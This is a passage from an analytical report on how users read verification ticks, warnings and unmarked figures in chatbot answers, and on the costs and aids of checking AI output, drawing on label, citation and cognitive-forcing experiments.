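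This explanation simplifies the mechanism. The 5.69% in Solatorio's demonstration came from a tool result and still failed verification, as would a correct figure that the model did not tag. The documentation's promise that users can see "which numbers you can trust" also goes further than the paper. A user who took it literally might trust a verified figure in a sentence about the wrong country and discard a correct figure that had no tag. Solatorio leaves the question of how people interpret the marks to future research.

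### Tool receipts and degrees of trust

Basu's system, NabaOS, uses more than two grades. It is for AI agents, chatbots that use tools such as an email search or a stock-price service. The software around the model runs each tool and stores a signed record, or receipt, of what the tool returned. The model doesn't have the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt for a search that never happened.

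The model then labels each statement in its answer as, for example, a direct tool result, an inference from one, or a report that a search found nothing. The software compares the statements with the receipts and assigns each one of five trust levels. If a medical agent reports a blood pressure of 120/80 and adds that this suggests a low risk of heart disease, the software can confirm the reading and label the risk as the agent's interpretation. With only a simple tick, the software would have to either mark the interpretation as verified or leave it looking like a guess.

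Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 invented exchanges in four languages. The table gives the share of claims at each level that were correct.

| Trust level | Correct |
|---|---|
| Fully verified | 98.7% |
| Mostly verified | 94.2% |
| Partial | 82.5% |
| Ungrounded | 71.2% |
| Unreliable | 23.4% |

Basu attributes most of the errors among fully verified claims to tools that returned wrong data. In these cases the claim matches the tool's output but the output itself is wrong, so neither a receipt nor a tick can reveal the error.

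Ungrounded claims have no tool result behind them, while unreliable ones have failed the checks. They correspond roughly to unmarked and flagged figures, respectively, in Solatorio's protocol. If the rates are approximately right, an interface that calls both kinds "unverified" hides a large difference between them. The 71.2% is especially hard to interpret, however, because Basu's table also describes ungrounded statements as opinions without a known right answer, so it is unclear what "correct" means for them.

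All five percentages also depend on how many errors the test contained. Basu planted errors in 1,200 of the exchanges and left 600 clean. NabaOS reportedly caught 91% of the errors and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean exchanges. But the six types of error were equally common, so the overall detection rate should match the average for the six types, which is only 87%. Depending on which rate is right, between 108 and 154 flawed answers would raise no alarm, along with 576 clean ones, so 16% to 21% of the answers that raised no alarm would contain a planted error. If only 5% of all answers contained an error, that share would be below 1%.

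NabaOS detected 87.6% of wrong counts, such as reporting five emails instead of three, and 89.1% of other altered facts, such as a changed stock price. Detection was lowest in Chinese, partly because Chinese groups large numbers in units of 10,000, which the software sometimes misread.

If NabaOS can't record the tool calls of an agent working on its own, it can repeat the agent's calculations and look for a second source, which adds 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. If the agent reports that a stock closed at $150 and another data service has $148.50, NabaOS flags the difference. A second source can expose an error that a comparison with the original would miss, unless it copied its number from the same place.

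## What readers take verified, unverified and unmarked figures to mean

The World Bank's protocol can mark a figure with a tick or a warning, or leave it unmarked. According to Solatorio, "the absence of a mark communicates uncertainty". The designer wants people to read unmarked figures this way, but nobody seems to have published an experiment on how they actually read them.

Suppose an analyst gets an answer with ten figures, of which six have ticks, one has a warning and three are unmarked. She could doubt the three because they lack a tick, or trust them because the software has already flagged the bad one. She could also assume that nobody has checked them and judge them as she would any other chatbot figure. All three readings are sensible, and the screen doesn't show which is right.

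### Marks on a chatbot's figures

The closest experiments are in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* by Law, Li and colleagues (2026), who built a chatbot that analyses visits to an online shop and lets users see how it got each figure. In their example, the chatbot reports that 31.3% of South African mobile users abandon their sessions between basket and checkout. A user who points at the number sees that it is the difference between the 67.3% who put something in their basket and the 36% who reached the checkout. Without those steps, a reader could easily take 31.3% as the share of people with something in their basket who gave up, which is about 47%. A second version of the software checks figures that users type in, and colours correct ones blue and wrong ones red.

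In the first experiment, 90 people whose jobs involved data analysis rated the accuracy of ten statements, all correct. Some saw only the statements, some also saw computer code, and some also saw the steps behind each figure. Those who saw the steps rated the statements as more accurate than those who saw only the statements did. In the second experiment, also with 90 people, some figures were wrong, and one group saw these in red with the conflicting result beside them. That group rated the wrong figures as less accurate than the other groups did.

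People therefore respond sensibly to a mark when a figure has one. But in each group, either every statement came with an explanation or none did, so nobody had to interpret an unmarked figure among marked ones. The colours also appeared alongside the calculation, and a reader who sees "10%" in red beside a result of 67.3% hardly needs the colour to notice the mismatch.

### What a missing mark should mean

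How far readers should trust an unmarked figure depends on which figures are left unmarked. Suppose a chatbot produces 100 figures, of which 90 are right. Software checks half of them at random and flags only the failures. It will check about 45 right figures and five wrong ones, and flag the five. That leaves 95 unmarked figures, 90 of them right, so an unmarked figure is 94.7% likely to be right, up from 90% before the check.

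If the software also ticks the 45 figures that passed, 45 right figures and five wrong ones remain unmarked. An unmarked figure is then 90% likely to be right, the same as if no figures were marked.

In Solatorio's protocol, though, the LLM chooses which figures to tag, so the checked figures aren't a random sample. Suppose 90 of 100 figures are right and the LLM has fabricated the other 10. If it tags 80% of the right figures and 20% of the fabricated ones, the verifier ticks 72 right figures and flags two fabricated ones. Of the 26 figures left unmarked, 18 are right, so an unmarked figure is only 69% likely to be right.

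All of these results follow from Bayes' rule, which is simplest here in terms of odds:

odds that a bare figure is right = odds for all figures × (share of right figures left bare / share of wrong figures left bare)

When 90% of figures are right, the odds that any given figure is right are 9 to 1. In the last case, the software leaves 20% of the right figures and 80% of the wrong ones unmarked, so the odds that an unmarked figure is right fall to 9 × (20/80), or 2.25 to 1.

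| What the software marks | Right figures left bare | Wrong figures left bare | Chance that a bare figure is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Failures only, after random checks on half | 100% | 50% | 94.7% |
| Failures and passes, after random checks on half | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Failures and passes, when the LLM tags mainly right figures | 20% | 80% | 69% |

Solatorio's claim fits the last row, and only if the LLM is better at tagging right figures than fabricated ones.

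Warnings can also mislead, because a strict matching rule can flag a correctly rounded figure. If this happened to one in ten of the 72 correct figures in the last example, warnings would appear on about seven correct figures and the two fabricated ones. A flagged figure would then be correct about 78% of the time, more often than an unmarked one. Most readers would probably trust ticked figures most, unmarked figures next and flagged figures least, so they would rank the last two in the wrong order.

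### Warnings on some false headlines

Fact-checkers can put warnings on some false stories on social networks, but they can't check everything (second row of the table). In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) suspected that readers would take the lack of a warning as a sign that a story had passed a fact-check.

Their model combines a reader's initial belief that a headline is true with the reader's beliefs about how likely fact-checkers are to have checked it and to have made a mistake. By Bayes' rule, a warning should lower belief in the marked headline, and the lack of a warning should raise belief in unmarked ones. If fact-checkers also mark the headlines that pass, unmarked headlines should no longer gain belief. The calculation above is a simple version of this model in which fact-checkers never make mistakes.

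In the first experiment, run in the summer of 2017, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half true and half fabricated. One group saw no labels. The other saw Facebook's label at the time, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", on six of the 12 false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the label lowered the average rating of the marked headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rating rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for unmarked false headlines and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These rises were about a third as large as the fall and would hardly matter for any one headline, but they were too consistent to be chance.

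The second experiment used a much more visible mark, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants, all willing to share political content online, saw 16 true and 16 false headlines and said which they would consider sharing. Before starting, they read that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, along with an explanation of their group's labels. One group saw no labels, another saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines, and a third saw those warnings and also "TRUE" on 12 of the true headlines.

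| Headlines participants would consider sharing | No labels | Only "FALSE" labels | "FALSE" and "TRUE" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, marked "FALSE" | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unmarked | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unmarked | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, marked "TRUE" | – | – | 46.0% |

The warnings nearly halved people's willingness to share the marked headlines, but made them more willing to share false headlines that had no warning. When true headlines also had marks, this side effect disappeared, as the model had predicted.

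People who saw only warnings had good reason to trust unmarked headlines more, because 16 of the 20 they saw (80%) were true, compared with 50% of all headlines for people who saw no labels. The unmarked false headlines also gained trust because they looked like the true ones around them. When some true headlines had marks as well, four true and four false ones remained unmarked, so a missing mark did not indicate whether a headline was true.

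The warnings also did more good than harm. Three-quarters of the false headlines had a warning, so people were willing to share about 21% of all false headlines, down from 29.8%. If fact-checkers had caught only one false headline in five and people had reacted the same way, the share would have risen to about 32%. The good and harm would have balanced if fact-checkers had caught a little under a third of the false headlines. Pennycook and colleagues point out that the side effect may be weaker when people think most headlines go unchecked.

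The same risk applies to software that flags a few bad figures and leaves the rest unmarked. If it catches one error in five, the other four may look safer than they would with no flags at all.

### What people thought a missing mark meant

Pennycook and colleagues also asked some participants directly about headlines without a warning. In the first experiment, 21.5% of those asked said that these headlines had been checked and verified, and only about half said that nobody had checked them yet.

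In the second experiment, 38.3% of the people who saw only warnings thought the unmarked headlines had been verified. The instructions had explained that a headline without a mark could be either unchecked or true. The correct answer, "it could be either", was not a listed option, but 6.3% wrote it in. Among people who saw both kinds of mark, 16.0% thought the unmarked headlines had been verified, although the instructions ruled this out.

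Perhaps one user in six could still misunderstand a chatbot's marks even when it explains them clearly. Analysts who use the same system every day might learn what the marks mean, but they might also never read the explanation, whereas the participants in this experiment saw theirs minutes before they started.

### From headlines to figures

Solatorio's protocol marks both passes and failures, so it resembles the condition in which the implied truth effect disappeared. But people in that condition became less willing to share unmarked true headlines (35.2%, down from 40.9%), although the lack of a mark gave no information about accuracy. An analyst may likewise discard a correct figure because others near it have ticks. This could easily happen to a correctly calculated margin, which the protocol can't yet tick.

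Trusting an unmarked figure less may do little harm if the reader responds by checking it. Looking up a growth rate takes a minute, and the lower trust is justified if the LLM leaves most fabricated figures unmarked. It is more of a problem when the reader replaces the figure with her own guess, or prefers a figure marked as verified that answers a slightly different question.

The effect may also differ in size between headlines and figures. People often have opinions about a political headline before they see a label, but few have one about Philippine growth in 2024, so a mark, or the lack of one, may influence them more. On the other hand, people share headlines for reasons other than accuracy, such as showing which side they are on. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that worry about looking foolish may have strengthened the labels' effect in the second experiment, and someone putting a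 figure into a client's report would have the same worry.

### Labels that change how people see unlabelled items

A similar side effect has since appeared with a label that marks pictures as AI-generated rather than claims as true or false. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people in the EU and the United States 24 social media posts, each with a claim and a picture. Half the claims were false, and AI had generated half the pictures. One group saw no labels, a second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI picture, and a third saw the same label applied with some mistakes.

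As intended, the label helped people reject false claims illustrated with AI pictures. They rejected 84.9% of these claims when the picture had the label and 82.1% when it didn't. But people in the groups with labels were also more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI pictures. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

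The label showed only where a picture came from, but people used it to judge whether the claim beside it was true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people may have expected the platform to label everything false, which would be an implied truth effect. Alternatively, the labels may have drawn attention to AI fakes and away from older tricks, such as a real photograph with a misleading caption. They also note that Altay and Gilardi found no such side effect from AI labels on headlines, so the effect may depend on the kind of content.

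General warnings can instead lower trust in unmarked items. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) describes work by Clayton and colleagues, who found that a general warning about misleading news also made people believe true headlines less. A chatbot that combines a standing disclaimer with flags on particular figures may therefore lower trust in its unmarked figures through the disclaimer and raise it through the flags, and nobody can predict from these experiments which effect would be larger.

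### Products without a trust label

In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) found that people trusted AI products with no label about as much as those with a middling one. If a missing mark communicated uncertainty, they should have trusted the unlabelled products less. The study used 16 invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Twelve had a red, yellow or green label, which supposedly showed how well the product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI, and four had no label. The 100 participants, from Germany and Austria, trusted green products most and red ones least.

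*Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) reports the same result from an earlier experiment, in which 102 people rated similar products with labels for data security and privacy. They had rated the unlabelled products before they learned about the labels, so they could not have been reacting to a missing label. People therefore seem to start with a middling opinion of an unfamiliar AI product. In the later experiment, labelled and unlabelled products appeared in random order, and the missing label apparently did not lower that opinion.

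Both experiments count against the idea that people automatically take a missing label as a warning, at least for products. A middling opinion of an unlabelled product can also be too generous. Suppose equal numbers of products would earn red, yellow and green labels, but certification is voluntary. If all the makers that expect red and half of those that expect yellow opt out, two-thirds of the unlabelled products deserve red. Pfeuffer makes a related point about certificates that have no grades. Shoppers may assume that a product without one hasn't been assessed yet, and so judge it too kindly.

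An LLM that rarely tags its fabricated figures creates the same pattern without any intent to hide them. Users who give unmarked figures an average level of trust would then trust them too much.

### Marks that people miss or misremember

People can draw conclusions from a missing mark only if they notice that it is missing and remember which figure lacked it. Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, showed 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter eight posts each, four of them false. Most participants saw warnings on the false posts. Afterwards, about 90% of the people in the warning groups said they had seen warnings, but on average they correctly recalled only 60% of the headlines that had one. An analyst who reads a page of figures in the morning and writes her report in the afternoon may do no better, especially if the marks disappear when she copies the figures into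 a spreadsheet.

People may also remember marks that were never there. In an experiment on persuasion by chatbots, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 509 people talked to a chatbot with no label identifying it as AI. Later, 150 of them (29.5%) reported seeing such a label. Nearly all of them knew they had been talking to a chatbot, so some probably inferred the label from that knowledge. Someone who knows that a company's system verifies its figures might similarly remember a tick beside a figure that had none.

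Some people doubt marks that are correct. In the group that saw only accurate AI labels, 67.3% told Höltervennhoff and colleagues that some AI pictures had no label, and 48.9% thought that some human-made pictures were labelled as AI-made. The questions implied that such mistakes existed, which probably raised both percentages.

### What students took "verified" to cover

A "verified" label can mislead people who think it covers more than it does. In *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026), first-year economics students at a British university received podcasts, answers to common questions and study guides that a lecturer had made with AI. The label on them, "AI-generated and academically verified", included the name of the teaching assistant who had checked the definitions, diagrams, examples and quiz answers against the course documents. She mainly checked that the materials were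 faithful to those documents, although she also judged whether the examples suited the students' level.

In interviews and feedback from 36 students, the checker's name mattered a great deal. One student said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA" (graduate teaching assistant). Dang and Nguyen suggest that an unknown or anonymous checker might not have earned the same trust. A software tick doesn't come from a person the user knows, though users may transfer their trust in the World Bank to figures that match its data.

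Dang and Nguyen conclude that the label encouraged students to use the material and that students still scrutinized it. The students' comments are more mixed. One said the label made him more critical, but that he now asked about depth instead of correctness. Another had been listening for mistakes and then relaxed, and a third said he could concentrate on understanding instead of fact-checking. These students had stopped checking the facts, as the university intended. That was reasonable, since a competent person had already checked them, but few of these students would have caught an error that she missed.

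The students spoke after their exam, and a research assistant took notes instead of recording them. The exam marks can't isolate the label's effect, because the students received new study material along with the label.

A label can also stay the same when the checking behind it becomes less thorough. Producing and checking a week's material took about half an hour. If the lecturer had doubled the number of podcasts without giving the assistant more time, the label would have looked the same. Workload doesn't affect software in this way, but a developer could loosen the matching rule from one decimal place to none, and the tick would not change either. Dang and Nguyen recommend recording who checked what, and when.

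### Audits, official statistics and drug approval

Older labels on important figures and products also cover less than they seem to. Auditors who give a company's accounts a clean opinion have reasonable assurance that the accounts as a whole contain no material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to affect decisions. They do not promise that every figure is right, that nobody has committed fraud or that the company will survive. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what an audit offers and what the public expects from it.

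Explaining an audit's scope doesn't necessarily close the gap between how auditors and readers understand it. Gold, Gronewold and Pott (2012), in *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap*, gave German auditors, financial analysts and students either a bare audit opinion or a full report that explained what an audit involves. The groups disagreed about the auditor's responsibilities, and the explanation did not reduce their disagreement.

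Readers stretch the meaning of a tick in the same way as they stretch the meaning of an audit, but the two checks differ. Auditors test a sample of transactions and assess whether the accounts fairly reflect the business, while a tick shows only that the chatbot copied one figure correctly.

Companies commonly print "unaudited" on their quarterly results instead of relying on readers to notice that the auditor's opinion is missing. A chatbot could similarly put "not checked" beside unmarked figures. This would make the figures hard to mistake for verified ones, but people might stop reading the labels if a long answer had many of them.

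Official statistics in the UK can earn the label "accredited official statistics" if the statistics regulator finds that they meet its code of practice. The label applies to the way a whole series is produced. An accredited growth rate, like one with a tick, can still change when better data arrive, so a reader who takes the label to mean that this quarter's figure is final has misunderstood it. It is hard to say how many people make this mistake, because surveys of public confidence mostly measure trust in the statistics office and its numbers.

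Readers can also take regulators' decisions on medical products to mean more than they do. In the United States, much medical software that uses AI reaches the market through "clearance", which generally means the regulator found it substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. Clearance does not establish how accurate the software's risk scores will be in a particular hospital. The clearest evidence that people misread such decisions comes from drugs, which must meet a different and usually stricter standard. *Communicating Uncertainties About Prescription Drugs to the Public* (2011), a national experiment by Schwartz and Woloshin with 2,944 American adults, found that 39% wrongly believed the regulator approves only extremely effective drugs, and a quarter believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

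In this case, an explanation helped. Participants chose between a newly approved heartburn drug and one that had been on the market for eight years. When they read that it takes time to establish whether a new drug is safe, 53% chose the older one, compared with 34% of those who got no explanation. The explanation was brief and directly relevant to their choice, while the audit report described auditing in general. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that this caused the different results. Still, the comparison is a reason to put "matches the World Bank's 2024 figure for the Philippines" beside a tick, where an analyst will see it when deciding whether to use the number, and not only on a help page.

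## When people check a figure, and what helps them find errors

Many figures have no mark, and even a ticked one may be in the wrong sentence, so readers still have to decide which figures to check themselves. A check is worthwhile if

chance of error × loss from an error × chance that the check finds it > cost of the check

Suppose a wrong figure would cost a firm $500, and a check takes $5 of an analyst's time and finds 90% of errors. If 2% of figures are wrong, checking one prevents an expected loss of $9 (0.02 × $500 × 0.9), so the check is worth doing. It isn't worth doing if only 0.2% are wrong, because the expected loss it prevents falls to $0.90. The break-even error rate is about 1.1%.

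The rule applies to each figure separately. If an error in a figure would cost $50,000, it is worth spending $90 to check it even at an error rate of 0.2%. The rule also assumes that the person who checks bears the loss. If the firm would lose $500 but the analyst would bear only $50 of that loss, she has little reason to check even when 2% of figures are wrong.

### Why better systems can let more errors through

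In 1,000 figures with an error rate of 2%, 20 are wrong. The analyst checks all 1,000, finds 18 of the errors and misses two. If a better system halves the error rate to 1%, checking costs more than it saves, so she stops and all ten errors reach her clients. Her decision is sensible, because the total cost of checks and errors falls from $6 to $5 per figure. But her clients now see five times as many errors, and without checks the error rate would have to fall to 0.2% for them to see only two again.

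People can also shorten their checks instead of stopping altogether. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models how much time they should spend. Suppose checking for t minutes leaves a share e^(−kt) of errors undiscovered, where k measures how easy errors are to find. If q is the error rate, L the loss from an error and c the cost of a minute, the expected cost per figure is

c × t + q × L × e^(−kt)

This is lowest where

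q × e^(−kt) = c / (k × L)

The left side is the share of figures that are wrong and that users miss. The right side does not contain q, so a better system saves users time, but they still miss just as many errors, until the system is so good that they stop checking altogether.

For example, suppose each minute of checking costs $1 and finds half of the remaining errors, and each missed error costs $500. The analyst should spend about 2.8 minutes per figure at an error rate of 2% and 1.8 minutes at 1%. Either way, about three wrong figures per 1,000 get through. If she believes the rate is 1% when it is 2%, she will work faster but let through twice as many errors as she should.

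Checking is faster and more accurate when errors are easier to find. If clearer sources let a user find three-quarters of the remaining errors each minute, she needs to check for only 1.9 minutes at an error rate of 2%, and half as many errors get through. Automated verification helps even more, because checking a copied figure then takes almost no effort.

The claim that the number of missed errors stays constant depends on the assumption that each minute of checking finds the same share of the remaining errors. *Counting the Bandages* also used AI reviewers, not people, to test its predictions about checking time and over-trust.

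### Why people miss rare errors

People are also less likely to find errors when errors are rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) tests language models, but it also describes research in which people watching for rare signals detected a smaller share of them as the signals became rarer and the watch got longer. An analyst who has compared 300 figures with their sources and found nothing wrong may glance at 14.2% and 12.4% and think they match. If her chance of finding an error falls from 90% to 60%, the break-even error rate rises from 1.1% to 1.7%, so she has even less reason to check.

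According to *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024), people who evaluate a machine's work instead of producing their own become less aware of what is going on, and they take longer to notice errors when they are busy. Correcting those errors later adds to their workload.

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) questions whether a factory should spend much effort looking for the one chocolate bar in several hundred that an AI has missed. A hospital might reasonably spend more effort looking for one wrong drug dose in several hundred. The paper also notes that participants in psychology experiments tend to favor accuracy over speed even when the payoffs don't justify it, so people may check less carefully at work than in the laboratory.

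### Citations that few people check

A citation makes checking easier, because the reader doesn't have to look for the source, but it can also make checking seem unnecessary. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. The software cited relevant web pages for some participants and, for others, pages picked at random from those it had found for earlier participants' questions.

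Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five could be due to chance. Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their regression implies a rise of only about 0.13 points in that case, compared with 0.39 for relevant citations. The 0.13-point rise could plausibly be due to chance, especially as the analysis treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people.

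Participants could hover over a citation to see its web address. They did this for only 9.8% of answers with citations, and 58% of participants never did it. They trusted answers less when they had checked the citations. Looking at an irrelevant address may have made them doubtful, or people who were already doubtful may have been more likely to look. After seeing a random citation, they did not trust later answers any less. People can't confirm a figure from a web address alone, so few of these checks could have found an error.

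Participants earned $2 whatever they did and lost nothing if an answer was wrong, so by the cost-benefit rule they had no reason to check. Their low rate of checking therefore does not prove that they trusted the chatbot too much. *Counting the Bandages* makes a similar point about experiments in general, and suggests varying the stakes or telling participants the error rate. But higher stakes may help only partly, because in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who could lose money on wrong answers still relied heavily on bad advice.

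### What people say they check and what conversations show

People say they are more careful than this. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 187 LLM users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of these, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. Some who said they always verify also admitted to relying on AI summaries uncritically. These answers are self-reported, like the checking times finance staff gave Macabacus, and Ryser and colleagues recruited partly through their university. They cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking it.

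A quarter of the users said they check more when a mistake would have worse consequences. One came close to stating the cost-benefit rule, saying they were more likely to check an answer if an error would matter more, if they couldn't judge the answer from their own knowledge, or if it seemed illogical. Others check only answers that seem strange, so they would miss a wrong margin of 14.2%, because that figure is normal for a healthy business.

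*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined about 98,000 conversations that users had made public or agreed to share. These included 368,644 replies to answers that contained something checkable. In 28.7% of these replies, the user asked for a source or confirmation, or said the answer was wrong. An AI model classified the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of those it had labelled as questioning the answer.

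This percentage counts how often users questioned an answer in the chat, not how often they verified one. The records don't show whether users clicked a link or looked elsewhere, so someone who silently compared a figure with the company's filing counts as accepting it. Asking "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although it only sends the question back to the same chatbot. A small group did much of the questioning. In a tenth of the longer conversations, users questioned more than 70% of the answers.

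The chatbots also gave users little to check. About 32% of the answers referred to research, experts, reports or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Some chatbots may have displayed sources that the records did not include.

### Documents, passages and explanations

The kind of evidence people see affects which errors they find. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, asked 162 American adults to judge 15 answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The answers covered each study's location and technology, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. For example, one correct answer was that feeding predators reduced attacks on nests from 53% to 22%, and the wrong version was that breeding success rose by 35%.

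The AI's original answers were all correct, so the researchers asked it to write plausible false ones, which made up about 30% of the total. Each participant had one of three kinds of support: the full article, the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, or an LLM's explanation without the article.

| | Full article | Retrieved passages | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
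| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The differences in correct judgements could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The calculated rows are based on the acceptance and accuracy rates and assume that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Irons and colleagues also compared the groups on wrong answers alone and confirmed that people with explanations caught significantly fewer errors than either other group.

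Overall accuracy hides this because it counts both kinds of mistake equally. In 100 answers, people given explanations would accept about 18 wrong answers and reject 1 right one. Those given passages would accept 6 wrong answers and reject 11 right ones, and those given the full article would accept 8 wrong answers and reject 6 right ones. The totals are similar, but accepting a wrong figure can do far more harm than rechecking a right one.

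Accuracy would be even more misleading for a better system. If only 5% of its answers were wrong and people still accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rates, those given explanations would score 95%, compared with 90% for those given the full article and 84% for those given passages. The explanation group would have the highest score while missing three of every five errors.

The explanations saved about 20 seconds per answer compared with the full article, which is worth $0.34 at a wage of $60 an hour. If 2% of the answers were wrong, people given explanations would miss about seven more errors per 1,000 answers than people given the full article. The time saved would then outweigh the extra missed errors only if each one cost less than about $50.

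The model's instructions probably explain part of the result. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. In fact, they used the same model that had written the answers, and told it to "justify why this answer is appropriate". It still sometimes explained that a wrong answer was wrong. A model told to look for contradictions might help people find more errors, and Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations that argue both for and against an answer.

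*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations reduce over-reliance only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the AI. The explanations in the CSIRO experiment gave people a reason to accept an answer but no article to compare it with. People may have assumed the explanation meant the answer had already been checked. The same may have happened in an earlier experiment, where readers who saw a diagram of an AI's reasoning opened fewer links.

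Passages have a different problem, which is that people may reject a correct answer if the three paragraphs don't contain everything needed to confirm it. In an exploratory analysis, the kind of support made no clear difference to accuracy on short answers, such as a location, but on lists and summaries, explanations led to lower accuracy than the full article did. A margin copied from one line of a filing is more like a short answer, so the kind of support may matter less for it than for a figure that needs several passages to interpret.

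The researchers excluded responses from people who did not open the supporting information, so the experiment measured how well people find errors when they check, but not how often they do so. The participants were also members of the public with no stake in the data, and Irons and colleagues suggest that professionals might be less willing to accept an LLM's explanation.

### Making people think before they accept a figure

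Designers can make people think before they see or accept the AI's answer, an approach researchers call cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

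Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some of them also saw a confidence percentage when the AI was uncertain. Others faced one of three kinds of forced reflection. They either made their own choice first and could then change it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
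| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong AI suggestion followed | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection made people follow fewer wrong suggestions, but it did not significantly change their overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%, apparently because people also rejected more correct suggestions. Even with forced reflection, they did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

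The 30-second wait would cost $0.50 per figure at $60 an hour, while clicking a button costs almost nothing. The experiment found no significant differences between the three methods, and Buçinca and colleagues did not report how long the other two took. People who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong, so a company that chooses a design by user satisfaction could easily pick one that lets more errors through.

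Participants also rated the system as more complex with forced reflection (2.95 out of 5) than with an immediate explanation (2.64). *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that such measures must slow people down enough to make them think, but that too much disruption can make them perform worse or trust the system less.

Giving people more than one answer to consider may not be enough to help them find errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people received "top-2" help from a model on 122 questions where its confidence was low. Their accuracy improved on the 46 questions the model got right, but not meaningfully on the 76 it got wrong.

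Making an estimate first can be more useful for forecasts, because a large gap between the user's number and the machine's helps identify forecasts worth investigating. In the earlier example, the standard deviation of the errors is 3 percentage points for the analyst's growth forecasts and 1.5 for the machine's. If the errors are independent, the two forecasts will differ by more than 6.7 points only about 5% of the time. A nearly made-up forecast, whose errors have a standard deviation of 15 points, will differ from hers by more than that about two-thirds of the time.

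Suppose five of every 100 machine forecasts are nearly made up. If she investigates only those that differ from her own by more than 6.7 points, she will look into about eight and find three of the five bad ones. If she investigated eight at random, she would find any bad ones less than half the time. However, she has to make 100 forecasts of her own, and she will also investigate about four good machine forecasts. The method doesn't suit a margin that she can look up.

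Software can also combine the analyst's forecast with the machine's, so the analyst doesn't have to decide how much weight to give the machine. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy. But a formula that gives the machine's forecast a weight of 0.8 will do so even when that forecast is made up, so someone still has to investigate large gaps between the two forecasts.

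### Telling people about a system's limits beforehand

Forced reflection slows every decision, whereas a briefing takes time only once. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested five briefings with 418 British adults. Each participant then saw 15 images of skin lesions, each with an AI's melanoma score, a reliability score for that prediction, and a map of the areas that influenced it.

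One group got basic information without examples. Other groups saw examples of confident predictions, uncertain predictions or both. The last group saw both and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image of the same lesion could greatly change the AI's prediction.

People who were told about this weakness trusted individual predictions more (0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1) than people who got only the basic information (0.67). They may have seen the disclosure as a sign of honesty, or felt that they understood the system better. The other briefings made no clear difference to trust. The briefings had minor, inconsistent effects on how long participants took, which was about 34 minutes on average.

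It is unclear whether the extra trust was a good thing. The briefing about limits brought trust closer to some measures of the AI's performance but not others. Participants never chose whether to follow a prediction, so the experiment can't show whether any briefing helped them reject wrong scores or made them reject right ones. The cases people saw explained much more of the variation in how well their trust matched the AI's performance than the briefings did.

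The participants' trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, probably because the researchers did not tell them the correct diagnoses.

### Learning from errors

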